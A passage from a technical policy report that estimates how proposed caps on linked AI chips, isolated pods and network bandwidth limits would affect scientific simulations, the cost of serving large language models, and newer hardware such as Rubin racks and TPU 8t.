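| Frontier, 2024 | 2 nodes | not published | under 42%, probably a few percent |

The Perlmutter figures are ranges because Sencan and colleagues grouped all jobs of 5 to 16 nodes together. If jobs of eight nodes or fewer used half of that group's computing time, about half of all computing time fits within eight nodes. The Polaris figure counts the hours users requested, but their jobs ran for only 17 percent of the requested time on average.

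The 42 percent limit for Frontier is based on figures from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which operates the machine. In 2024, jobs on at least a fifth of the nodes, or about 7,500 GPUs, used 57.55 percent of the computing time, leaving about 42 percent for smaller jobs. An isolated pod could hold 32 nodes of any of these machines, enough to run the jobs that use 62 to 83 percent of Perlmutter's computing time (own arithmetic).

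Job sizes depend partly on the centre's policies. OLCF gives large jobs priority and aims for them to use at least 35 percent of its computing time. *More for Less* (2025) reports that users of Cori, an older machine, requested a single node for over 75 percent of jobs, while the minimum job size on Theta, another older machine, was 128 nodes. Rules like Theta's encourage users to bundle many independent calculations into one large job. Under a cap, users could easily run those calculations separately, so the table probably understates how much work could continue unchanged.

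Some of the larger jobs could also run on fewer GPUs, though more slowly. On Perlmutter, jobs that never used more than 15 percent of their GPU memory took up 37 percent of the computing time. A job like that running on about 50 nodes would fit into the memory of eight (own arithmetic).

Better chips also let the same job run on fewer nodes. According to OLCF (2026), a simulation of a virus with just over a million atoms needed 256 nodes of a supercomputer around 2006. Researchers now routinely run it on a single Frontier node.

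University clusters probably have more small jobs than the national centres. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) lists ten days of use on a GPU cluster that 12 departments share. Chemistry and chemical engineering reserved 61 percent of the GPU time. Many of their calculations should fit on a few GPUs, but the breakdown by department doesn't include job sizes.

In AI development, too, a small share of jobs uses most of the computing time. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that on a Japanese cluster for language-model development, jobs on 17 or more eight-GPU nodes made up 3.3 percent of all jobs but used 73.3 percent of the GPU time. All of those jobs were too large for an isolated pod.

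These estimates assume that a centre could divide its machine into small clusters and keep them in one building. If a ban used the MIRI draft's definition of a cluster, which includes all chips in one location, Perlmutter's operator would have to spread its GPUs over hundreds of sites, and this would affect even single-node users.

### Replacing one long run with many short ones

Scientists can sometimes recast a tightly coupled problem as independent runs. In molecular dynamics, the usual tool is a Markov state model. Researchers start many short simulations from different shapes of a protein, sort the shapes they see into states, and count how often the protein moves from one state to another within a fixed time $\tau$. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$, the estimated probability of such a move is

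$$T_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{ik}}$$

Raising the matrix $T$ to the power $n$ gives the probabilities after a time $n\tau$, which can be much longer than any of the simulations.

Suppose a protein takes 100 microseconds on average to fold. In a run of 100 nanoseconds, it has about a 0.1 percent chance of folding, so 10,000 such runs should contain about ten folding events, enough to estimate the folding rate to within roughly 30 percent. At the speed of GROMACS on four H100s, the runs would take 15 hours on 1,000 separate four-GPU servers, while one continuous run of the same total length would take 20 months on a single server (own arithmetic).

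The method requires that the next move depend only on the current state. If a state combines shapes that behave differently, the predicted rates can be badly wrong. The model also leaves out shapes that none of the runs reached. Researchers therefore often run the simulations in rounds and start each new round from rarely visited states.

Weighted ensemble simulations estimate how often a rare event happens by running many copies of a simulation, each starting with a share of the total probability, called its weight. At regular intervals, the program splits copies that have made unusual progress toward the event, dividing their weight between the new copies, and merges copies in crowded regions. The rate of the event is the weight that reaches the target per unit of time. Computers exchange only a little data, and only at these intervals. A good measure of progress is hard to choose, and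 with a poor one the program keeps copying simulations that are unlikely to reach the target.

Lattice QCD already divides its work this way once the configurations exist. Aarts and colleagues explain that physicists solve the quark equations many times on each configuration, starting from different points, because noise swamps many of the signals they want to measure. These solutions are independent, but each has to fit in memory. On a lattice of 128³ × 256 points, a complete set of solutions for one starting point takes up about 620 GB in single precision. Under the 16-H100 cap, memory would hold only one such set alongside the gluon field (own arithmetic), and many measurements combine several.

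The chain that produces the configurations is harder to divide, and so is a climate simulation in which the deep ocean takes centuries to adjust to a change. Scientists can't start separate runs at different points in that adjustment without first knowing the ocean's state at each point.

Independent runs also don't help when a single simulation state is too large to fit in a small machine's memory. OLCF describes a turbulence simulation with 35 trillion grid points. Storing just one four-byte number per point takes 140 TB, about 110 times the memory that the 16-H100 cap allows (own arithmetic).

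## What would serving large language models cost with fewer closely linked chips?

A language model that fits on one server needs no fast network, but the largest open models, with 1.6 to 2.8 trillion parameters, fill much of a server's memory or exceed it. Large providers often spread such models over racks of 72 closely linked GPUs. In the most detailed public tests, servers of eight GPUs cost about as much per token as racks when answers can be slow, but can cost about four times as much when users want fast answers.

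### Prefill, decode and batching

Serving a request has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and the GPUs read the model's weights from memory again for every token. The model also keeps a KV cache of intermediate results for each token of the conversation, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text.

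Long prompts would interrupt other users' answers, so many providers run prefill and decode on separate GPUs and send the cache from one group to the other. In *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), this arrangement beat shared GPUs at almost every speed tested on Nvidia hardware.

Decode is only affordable with batching, in which the GPUs compute the next token for many users in one step. Erdil gives the time per step for an ordinary model on one chip as

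$$t = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $p$ the bytes per parameter, $B$ the memory bandwidth, $b$ the number of users in the batch and $C$ the arithmetic speed. The first term, the time to read the weights, doesn't depend on the number of users. An H100 needs about 23 milliseconds to read a 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, and it could serve one user or about 330 in that time (own arithmetic, ignoring the memory for their conversations). Each user would get 43 tokens per second either way, but with a full batch each token would cost 330 times less.

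Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that one user receives. Raising it requires shorter steps and usually smaller batches, so fewer users share the cost of each step.

### Why providers spread experts over many GPUs

Most large models today are mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model with 671 billion parameters, has 58 such layers with 256 experts each, and every token passes through eight experts per layer. In a batch of 256 tokens, each expert therefore processes eight tokens on average, but the GPU has to read all of that expert's weights to process them.

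Expert parallelism splits each layer's experts across GPUs. Each GPU then reads fewer weights per step, and its experts receive tokens from users on all the GPUs. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, each layer has 384 experts, so a GPU holds 96 if four GPUs share them and 24 if sixteen do.

The experts in DeepSeek R1 take up about 330 GB at 4-bit precision. Eight B200 GPUs, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, would each need 5.3 milliseconds per step to read their share, and 32 would each need 1.3 milliseconds. At 125 tokens per second, a user receives a token every 8 milliseconds, so the group of eight would spend two-thirds of that time reading experts (all own arithmetic). Speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one step, relaxes the time limit for both groups.

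### The traffic between experts

The price of spreading experts is two exchanges of data in every expert layer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink*, describe them as dispatch, which sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts, and combine, which returns the results. In DeepSeek R1, a token is a list of 7,168 numbers at this point. With 8-bit numbers on the way out and 16-bit numbers on the way back, the traffic per token is

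$$58 \times 8 \times 7{,}168 \times (1+2)\ \text{bytes} \approx 10\ \text{MB}$$

A GPU with a link of 50 GB per second, the usual 400 Gbit/s port, could therefore process at most 5,000 tokens per second. With Blackwell-generation NVLink, which runs at 900 GB per second, the maximum would be 90,000. After the tenfold bandwidth cut, a link between servers would allow 250 tokens per second (own arithmetic).

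These ceilings are slightly too low, because Li and colleagues' software sends a token only once to each GPU, even if that GPU holds several of the token's experts. With random routing over 32 GPUs, this saves about an eighth of the traffic (own arithmetic). But speculative decoding adds traffic, which lowers the ceilings, because wrongly guessed tokens also have to be sent to experts.

When few users share the GPUs, bandwidth hardly matters. A few tokens per GPU would cross NVLink in less than a microsecond, but Li and colleagues measured tens of microseconds for each round trip of dispatch and combine, mostly because the GPUs had to synchronise. At 30 microseconds per layer, these round trips would add 1.7 milliseconds to every step (own arithmetic).

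### Racks of 72 against servers of eight

In May 2026, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis used its InferenceX benchmark to compare Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack with eight-GPU B200 servers linked by 400 Gbit/s Ethernet. Both systems used GPUs of the same generation. They ran DeepSeek R1 at 4-bit precision, with speculative decoding, separate prefill, and prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each.

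SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports the results below. The costs are for a large company that owns its hardware, at $2.21 per GPU-hour for the rack and $1.95 for the servers. Token counts include prompts.

| Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per GPU, rack | Tokens per second per GPU, servers | Cost per million tokens, rack | Cost per million tokens, servers | Server cost relative to rack |
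|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | $0.0435 | $0.0441 | 1.01 |
| 45 | 12,508 | 10,853 | $0.0491 | $0.0499 | 1.02 |
| 60 | 11,017 | 9,185 | $0.0557 | $0.0590 | 1.06 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | $0.0655 | $0.0777 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | $0.0905 | $0.1778 | 1.96 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | $0.1486 | $0.5755 | 3.87 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | $0.3194 | $0.9292 | 2.91 |
| 175 | 826 | 429 | $0.7430 | $1.2638 | 1.70 |
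| 200 | 432 | 332 | $1.4215 | $1.6314 | 1.15 |
| 225 | 262 | 241 | $2.3450 | $2.2454 | 0.96 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | $3.2962 | $2.8067 | 0.85 |

At 300 tokens per second, only the servers could keep up.

The servers never spread a group of experts over more than eight GPUs, so the experts didn't have to communicate over the slow Ethernet. The gap therefore measures the performance the servers lose by keeping these groups small. Spreading the experts over Ethernet would probably have lowered each GPU's output when users were served slowly. At about 21 tokens per second per user, each decoding GPU produced roughly 10,000 tokens per second (own arithmetic), twice the ceiling for experts linked at 50 GB per second.

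The rack spread the model's experts over 16 or 32 GPUs only at intermediate service speeds. For the slowest service it used groups of four, because the batches were large enough to give every expert plenty of tokens without a larger group. For the fastest it used groups of eight, as the servers did, so its higher price made it the worse choice.

The 3.87-fold gap at 125 tokens per second is less certain than it appears in the table, because SemiAnalysis interpolated between measured points and the rack had none between 91 and 164 tokens per second. The speed at which the gap is largest also depends on the software. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens per second a GPU in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as one in a server, but hardly any more at 130.

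Many users would not notice the difference. Patel and colleagues found that the median provider of DeepSeek R1 delivered about 35 tokens per second, a speed at which the two systems cost almost the same. Coding agents, which make many model calls to complete long tasks, cover a wider range of speeds. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) describes another benchmark that tests them at 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second.

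Even the largest gap is smaller than the gain from one new generation of hardware. *Inference TCO & Architecture Analysis* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) found in early tests that Nvidia's next rack, Vera Rubin, ran DeepSeek R1 at five times the performance per dollar of the GB200 rack.

### Larger models and coding agents

Agents now make up most of the traffic in commercial inference, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). The paper's benchmark replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output. Most of the input was already cached from earlier turns.

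The table compares servers of eight B300 GPUs with the matching GB300 rack. The B300 is a version of Blackwell with more memory. The figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 performance per dollar* and *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar*. Kimi K3 is a Chinese open model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Model | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens, servers | Cost per million tokens, rack | Server cost relative to rack |
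|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 76 | $0.14 | $0.036 | 3.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 119 | $0.19 | $0.058 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 161 | $0.30 | $0.065 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | $0.037 | $0.009 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 111 | $0.073 | $0.028 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 151 | $0.121 | $0.179 | 0.7 |

Batch size, the number of requests in progress at once, explains much of the pattern. At 161 tokens per second, Kimi K3 had a batch size of about 33 on the rack and about one on servers. At 151 tokens per second, DeepSeek V4 Pro had a batch size of no more than about two on either system, so the rack's extra links were of little use.

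For other models, servers of eight chips are often cheaper than racks. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* found this for MiniMax M3, which has about 430 billion parameters, and attributes it to the rack's higher price and immature software, including a request router that became a bottleneck. For GLM 5.3, which has 744 billion parameters, SemiAnalysis found a B200 server 5 percent cheaper than a GB300 rack at 150 tokens per second. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, racks cost more than five times as much as B200 servers for Qwen3.5 at 200 tokens per second with fixed-length prompts, but the racks used 8-bit numbers and the servers used more efficient 4-bit ones.

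Even for Kimi K3, eight-GPU AMD servers delivered more performance per dollar than the rack when a complete answer took between 40 and 60 seconds, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*.

The agent results are much less stable than the May comparison. For DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 110 tokens per second, the GB300 rack costs $0.028 per million tokens in the table above but $0.098 in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar*, probably because the software changed between the two snapshots. At the higher figure, B200 servers are cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts the rack's cost per token 54 percent above that of B200 servers for the same model at 50 tokens per second, but 63 percent below it for Kimi K3.

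The dashboard also warns that its costs for systems that run prefill and decode on separate GPUs count only one of the two groups, so comparing them with systems that share GPUs is "not an apples-to-apples comparison". This could make racks look too cheap next to servers that use the same GPUs for both phases. The large advantage for racks on Kimi K3 appears in several snapshots and is probably real, but the exact ratios are not very reliable.

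### Long prompts

A single long prompt can keep hundreds of GPUs busy, which might suggest that prefill needs even larger groups than decode. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) simulates prefill for a slightly enlarged DeepSeek R1 on B300 GPUs. It compares 72-GPU racks, joined by a network providing 100 GB per second per GPU, with a single optical network that gives 1,152 GPUs four times NVLink's bandwidth.

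Lightmatter, which has Madhavan and colleagues' presentation of the results on its website, has a commercial interest in the study because it sells optical links of this kind. One of the researchers, Thomas Graham, co-founded the company, according to MIT News.

For 64 prompts of 128,000 tokens each, one rack needed 56.1 seconds of computation and 20.3 seconds of communication. Four racks cut computation to 14.3 seconds, but communication rose to 35.5 seconds because much of the data had to cross the slower network. The optical network reduced communication to 2.3 seconds. For prompts of a million tokens on 1,152 GPUs, the optical network made prefill 2.3 times faster.

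The same figures suggest that if a provider lost the links between racks and had to keep each prompt within one rack, users would wait longer but the provider would spend less per token. If computation and communication barely overlap, four racks finish in about 50 seconds and one rack in about 76, but four racks use 2.6 times as much GPU time (own arithmetic).

Much smaller groups of GPUs would process the longest prompts very slowly. The estimates in the table come from dividing the simulated computation by the number of GPUs, ignoring communication and assuming that none of the prompt is cached (own arithmetic).

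| Prompt | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 16 seconds | 8 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 1 million tokens | 16 minutes | 8 minutes | 52 seconds |

Agents rarely start from an empty cache. If 95 percent of a 128,000-token prompt is already cached, four GPUs could process the rest in about a second. But an agent that reads a large collection of documents for the first time would have to wait for the GPUs to process all of it.

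Ordinary interactive service gained little even from the optical network. In a second simulation by Madhavan and colleagues, with 8,000-token prompts and small batches, the slowest 1 percent of first tokens arrived 12 to 20 percent sooner. Complete answers arrived at most 5 percent sooner, because the decode GPUs were already fully occupied. None of these results comes from real optical hardware, and the simulations leave out its cost.

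### Do current models fit under the 16-H100 cap?

The 16-H100 cap would ban the B200 and B300 servers in all these comparisons, as well as racks. A B200 has 192 GB of memory and a B300 has 288 GB, so the 1,280 GB limit allows six B200s or four B300s, a total of 1,152 GB in either case.

DeepSeek V4 Pro would fit on six B200s. Its weights take up 800 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and somewhat more in practice because some parts stay at higher precision. In Quilici and colleagues' tests, a B200 server could cache 22 million tokens, and a B300 server, with 768 GB more memory, could cache 43 million. The difference implies about 37 KB per token, so six B200s could cache roughly 11.5 million tokens alongside the weights, enough for 130 requests of median length (own arithmetic).

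This is about half the room that a full B200 server has, and memory strongly affects cost. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* reports that racks with 50 percent more memory per GPU delivered up to 2.31 times the performance per dollar on this model. With six GPUs instead of eight, each would also have to read a third more weights per step. Serving DeepSeek V4 Pro under the cap would therefore cost more than the results for eight-GPU servers suggest, especially for fast service.

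Kimi K3 would not fit in the 1,280 GB of memory the cap allows. Its published weights take up 1.56 TB, as do those of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to the GPU cloud company Spheron. Both models can run on one B300 server, although the developer recommends at least 64 accelerators. Engineers would have to compress Kimi K3 below 3.7 bits per parameter just to fit the weights, with no room left for users' conversations (own arithmetic). Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, which they believe are about the same size. If they are right, the cap would also stop Anthropic from serving those models in their present form.

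Technically, two small clusters could share a model that is too large for one. In pipeline parallelism, the first cluster computes the first half of the layers and the second computes the rest, so each token crosses the link between them only once. For a model as wide as DeepSeek R1, this sends 14 KB per token over the link, about 700 times less than expert parallelism, so a 25 Gbit/s link could carry more than 200,000 tokens per second (own arithmetic).

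Tests with Kimi K3 suggest that splitting a model across servers need not be expensive. The model's weights need at least two B200 servers, but SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* found that B200s cost 23 percent less per token than B300s at 53 tokens per second and 10 percent less at 142. At 98 tokens per second, however, B300s were 12 percent cheaper. As with the climate model ICON, the rule that counts cooperating clusters as one would do more harm than the 25 Gbit/s limit.

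That rule would also prevent small clusters from splitting prefill and decoding between them. Sending the cache from one to another would make them count as a single cluster, so the same six B200s would have to do both jobs.

Limits on linking chips would affect smaller models much less. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, takes up about 200 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A provider could run it on two or three B200s and add as many separate copies as demand required.

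### What would isolated pods and slower networks do?

Isolating pods would barely change the cost of computing each token, because a pod of 128 GPUs can contain a complete NVL72 rack. The difficulty would be getting data in and out at 1 Mbit/s.

New weights would arrive slowly. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB at two bytes per parameter and would take 75 days to transfer. Kimi K3 would take 144 days (own arithmetic). Operators would have to bring in new models on disks, and inspectors would have to check that nobody used those disks to carry training data between pods.

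Cached conversations would have to stay in their pods. At 37 KB per token, the cache for a median agent request is about 3 GB and would take seven hours to leave a pod. The conversation's text is only about 350 KB, which the link could send in under three seconds (own arithmetic, at four bytes per token). If a user's pod was full or had failed, another pod could receive the text and recompute the cache. Routing users back to the same pod whenever possible would avoid most of this recomputation.

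A 1 Mbit/s link could not carry even the text generated by a busy pod. At 25 tokens per second per user, 128 GPUs with the rack's May performance could generate about 900,000 tokens per second, or 29 Mbit/s of plain text. The link could carry about 3 percent of that (own arithmetic). Compression would reduce the traffic, but probably not by a factor of 29.

Agents produce less new text per GPU. SemiAnalysis reports that the GB300 rack processed 11,814 tokens per second per GPU when running Kimi K3 at 107 tokens per second per user. If 95 percent of those tokens came from the cache, a full pod would need about 2.4 Mbit/s for new input (own arithmetic). Compression might bring that under the limit, as long as the pod stored each conversation and users sent only new input.

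Scher and Thiergart wanted pods to have enough outside bandwidth for inference tokens, so the bandwidth tested in this report is too low for 2026 hardware. A 30 Mbit/s link would remove most of the loss for chat services, but sending one 200 GB gradient would still take about 15 hours (own arithmetic).

The tenfold bandwidth cut would be much milder. It doesn't affect NVLink, so racks and servers would keep their groups of experts. In the May test at about 21 tokens per second per user, each prefill GPU in the B200 servers had to send about 5 Gbit/s of cache to the decode GPUs, well below the 20 Gbit/s that would remain (own arithmetic, assuming an 8-bit cache). Sending a 3 GB agent cache would take 1.2 seconds through one port, or 0.15 seconds if split across all eight ports of a server. Quilici and colleagues say that in most agent services nine out of ten requests get their first token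 within 0.2 to 5 seconds, so some users would notice a delay of 1.2 seconds, but few would notice 0.15 seconds.

### The yearly bill for an illustrative provider

Suppose a provider processes a trillion tokens a day, including prompts, which is about 1 percent of what Google reported in 2026. Slow service runs at 45 tokens per second per user and fast service at 125. The table uses the costs from the May comparison and assumes the GPUs are always fully used (own arithmetic).

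| Yearly cost | 90% slow, 10% fast | 50% slow, 50% fast |
|---|---|---|
| Racks of 72 | $21.6 million | $36.1 million |
| Servers of eight | $37.4 million | $114.1 million |
| Extra cost of servers | $15.8 million | $78.1 million |
| Extra cost if the servers' fast service runs at 100 tokens per second | $1.3 million | $5.5 million |

Nearly all of the extra cost comes from fast service. With the first mix, the provider would need about 2,200 GPUs in servers instead of 1,100 in racks, and more than half of those in servers would generate the tenth of the tokens sold as fast service. Slowing that service from 125 to 100 tokens per second would avoid over 90 percent of the extra cost with either mix. A provider that had to give up racks would therefore probably sell somewhat slower answers instead of paying the full extra cost.

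Of the three test limits, only the 16-H100 cap would force providers to give up racks. It would also ban the eight-GPU B200 servers used in this calculation, so the extra cost under the cap would be higher than estimated. The estimate also leaves out customers who want a model as large as Kimi K3, which the provider could not offer under the cap at any speed.

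## How does a fixed cap fare as manufacturers link more chips together?

The eight-GPU Blackwell servers in the cost comparisons above already exceed the 16-H100 cap. A 72-GPU rack of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips has about 40 times the computing capacity the cap allows. How quickly a cap becomes outdated depends mostly on whether drafters state it in chips, computing capacity, memory or bandwidth.

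### Current and planned domains

| System | Linked chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trn2 UltraServer | 64 | in use |
| Nvidia GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | 72 | in use |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | in production |
| AMD Helios | 72 | announced |
| Nvidia Kyber NVL144 | 144 | planned for 2027, reportedly delayed to 2028 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | in use |
| Nvidia NVL576 | 576 | planned, in small numbers |
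| Nvidia NVL1152 | 1,152 | planned for the generation due in 2028 |
| Google TPU 8i | 1,152 | announced in 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 | announced in 2025 for late 2026 |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | announced in 2026 |

Nvidia kept 72 GPUs per rack for Rubin but made the links faster. Each Rubin GPU has 3 TB per second of NVLink bandwidth, according to Nvidia, although the company gave a figure of 3.6 TB at launch. Blackwell has 1.8 TB per second. Google's inference chip, the TPU 8i, has 19.2 Tbit/s, or 2.4 TB per second (SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*).

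Domains of the same size can work differently. In an NVL72 rack, every GPU can reach every other through a single switch. Google's training chip, the TPU 8t, links directly only to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, so messages to distant chips pass through others. The TPU 8i has a flatter network that cuts the longest path from about 16 hops to 7.

Nvidia's larger domains are still plans. SemiAnalysis claims that the 144-GPU rack has been delayed by problems with a circuit board (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia denied the delay (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). A few days later, its chief executive promised large numbers of Rubin machines but did not address the reported delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

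### What limits the size of a domain

Copper cables are the main reason most of Nvidia's domains stay within one rack. At 224 Gbit/s per lane, a signal travels only about a metre through passive copper, and at 448 Gbit/s only tens of centimetres, according to Madhavan and colleagues. They put the practical limit for electrical domains at 72 to 144 GPUs. The links and memory also have to share the limited space along the edge of the chip.

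Optical links reach much further than copper, but ordinary plug-in optics use more than 20 picojoules per bit, compared with about 5. A Blackwell GPU using its links at full speed would therefore need about 290 watts for them instead of 72 (own arithmetic). For this reason, Nvidia plans to keep copper inside the rack and use optics between racks, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*. They warn that the plans for the 1,152-GPU system are very likely to change.

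Switches are another constraint, because the cost of a switched network like Nvidia's grows faster than the number of GPUs (Shou, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *InfinitePOD*). Google's TPUv4 avoided much of this cost by wiring chips directly into cubes of 64 and joining the cubes with optical switches, but the number of ports on those switches limited the domain to 4,096 chips. Shou and colleagues propose putting a small optical switch into each cable connector, and estimate that the resulting network would cost 31 percent as much as the NVL72's. If this works at scale, cost would no longer limit domains to their present size.

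Larger racks are also hard to build, power and cool. Nvidia's 2025 plan for the Kyber rack called for liquid cooling, 600 kilowatts of power and 2.5 million parts (DatacenterDynamics). The circuit board matters because connecting 144 GPUs with copper instead would take more than 20,000 cables, according to *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a Chinese news report by 龙. Nvidia also tried placing two 72-GPU racks back to back, but dropped the idea after cloud companies objected to the odd design and the maintenance it would need.

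### Converting the cap into newer chips

The MIRI draft measures computing capacity by total processing performance (TPP), which also appears in US export rules:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each input. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824. The limit for a cluster is 16 times that, or 253,184.

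A Rubin GPU performs 17,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 140,000, equal to 8.8 H100s. The table applies the formula to Nvidia's recent chips, using the speeds in Madhavan and colleagues' paper for the B200 and B300 (own arithmetic).

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Chips allowed by computing capacity | Chips allowed by memory | Chips allowed by both | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
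| H100 | 1.0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 1,280 GB |
| B200 | 2.3 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1,152 GB |
| B300 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1,152 GB |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 288 GB |

Two Rubins would exceed the limit by 11 percent. A Blackwell rack has about 10 times the permitted capacity, and a full Rubin rack, which equals 637 H100s, has about 40 times. Google Cloud says a full group of TPU 8t chips runs at 121 exaflops (121 × 10^18 operations per second). StorageReview specifies that this is for 4-bit numbers, so the group has about 1,900 times the permitted capacity (own arithmetic).

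The draft defines an H100-equivalent by two measures, 16-bit speed and TPP, which agree for the H100 but not for newer chips such as Rubin. Nvidia improved low-precision arithmetic much more than 16-bit arithmetic, so by 16-bit speed a Rubin equals only four H100s and the cap would allow three Rubins. The draft measures clusters by adding up their chips' TPP but doesn't specify which bit length to use. US export rules use whichever format gives the highest TPP, as the table does.

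Replacing H100s with Rubins would cut the memory an operator could have under the cap by more than three-quarters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which fits on six B200s, would not fit on one Rubin. The finest global grid for the climate model ICON would coarsen from about 15 km to about 32 km (own arithmetic). Under the cap, older chips would be better for work that needs memory more than arithmetic.

Scher and colleagues also consider lowering the limit to eight H100-equivalents. A single Rubin GPU would then count as a covered cluster.

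### Chips, computing capacity, memory or bandwidth?

The next table shows how long the largest permitted cluster would take to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run, which the MIRI draft bans. Like the earlier estimates, it assumes 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation (own arithmetic).

| Form of cap | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity | 2 years | 2 years | 3.6 years |
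| 1,280 GB of memory | 2 years | 2.3 years | 11 months |
| 16 chips | 2 years | 11 months | 12 weeks |
| 128 chips | 3 months | 40 days | 10 days |

Of these caps, only the one on computing capacity doesn't weaken. Rubin takes longer under it because only one whole chip fits within the limit. A cap on memory weakens more slowly than a cap on chips, since a Rubin has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but almost nine times the speed. The memory cap would weaken faster if manufacturers sold chips with less memory for the same computing capacity.

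A limit stated in chips must also define a chip. A Rubin GPU consists of two large pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Nvidia first named its Rubin rack NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it NVL72, counting packages. In the post announcing the change, Nvidia still describes the Kyber rack as connecting 576 GPUs, counting four dies in each of 144 packages. An isolated pod of 128 accelerators could contain 128 Rubins if the limit counts packages, or 64 if it counts dies.

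A fixed bandwidth cap becomes stricter for some users and weaker for others. A Rubin reads its memory about six times as fast as an H100, so a lattice QCD program would compute faster and spend a larger share of its time waiting for a slow network. For blocks of 96⁴ points, if the program doesn't overlap communication with computation, the tenfold bandwidth cut would slow the Dirac operator about 7 times on Rubins, compared with 3.2 times on H100s (own arithmetic).

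The cut doesn't affect links within a scale-up domain, so it restrains AI training less as domains grow. A full group of 9,600 TPU 8t chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 38 days without using the scale-out network (own calculation, assuming 8-bit arithmetic runs at half the 4-bit speed). To stay effective, a bandwidth limit would have to cover the links within domains too, or be combined with a limit on domain size.

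### Splitting or replacing existing racks

Owners would have to split their racks only under a rule stricter than the MIRI draft, such as the 16-H100 cap, or if the coalition's technical body used its power to restrict bandwidth.

Operators can already divide an NVL72 rack in software by setting its switches so that groups of GPUs can't reach each other. Cloud companies use this to separate customers. But an operator who controls the setting can reverse it, probably within minutes. Removing the switches would be easier to inspect and slower to undo, though a violator who had kept the parts could reinstall them. A more lasting restriction would have to be built into the chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could resist secret tampering by a state. They think retrofitting could take another one or two years if authorities were already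 tracking the chips.

Even chips that were permanently split up would still count as a cluster under the draft's definition if they stayed in the same location. The draft also forbids owners from splitting up clusters to escape regulation. To comply with a ban based on this definition, an owner would have to move the 72 GPUs of a Rubin rack to 72 separate places.

Moving them would also require new circuit boards. Nvidia mounts Rubin GPUs in pairs on a board with one CPU, and each pair is just over the limit. Slowing both GPUs by 10 percent would be enough to comply if the treaty counted the reduced speed. Disabling one GPU might not help, because the draft treats broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

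Manufacturers could design separate products for a capped market, as Nvidia did with the A800 for China. Nvidia already sells Rubin in groups of four for science, and a PNY datasheet lists a server with eight. These equal about 35 and 71 H100s (own arithmetic), so both still exceed the cap. If the cap applied worldwide, manufacturers would have a strong incentive to make a single-GPU version. Under the MIRI draft, most of their sales would probably still be racks for monitored sites.

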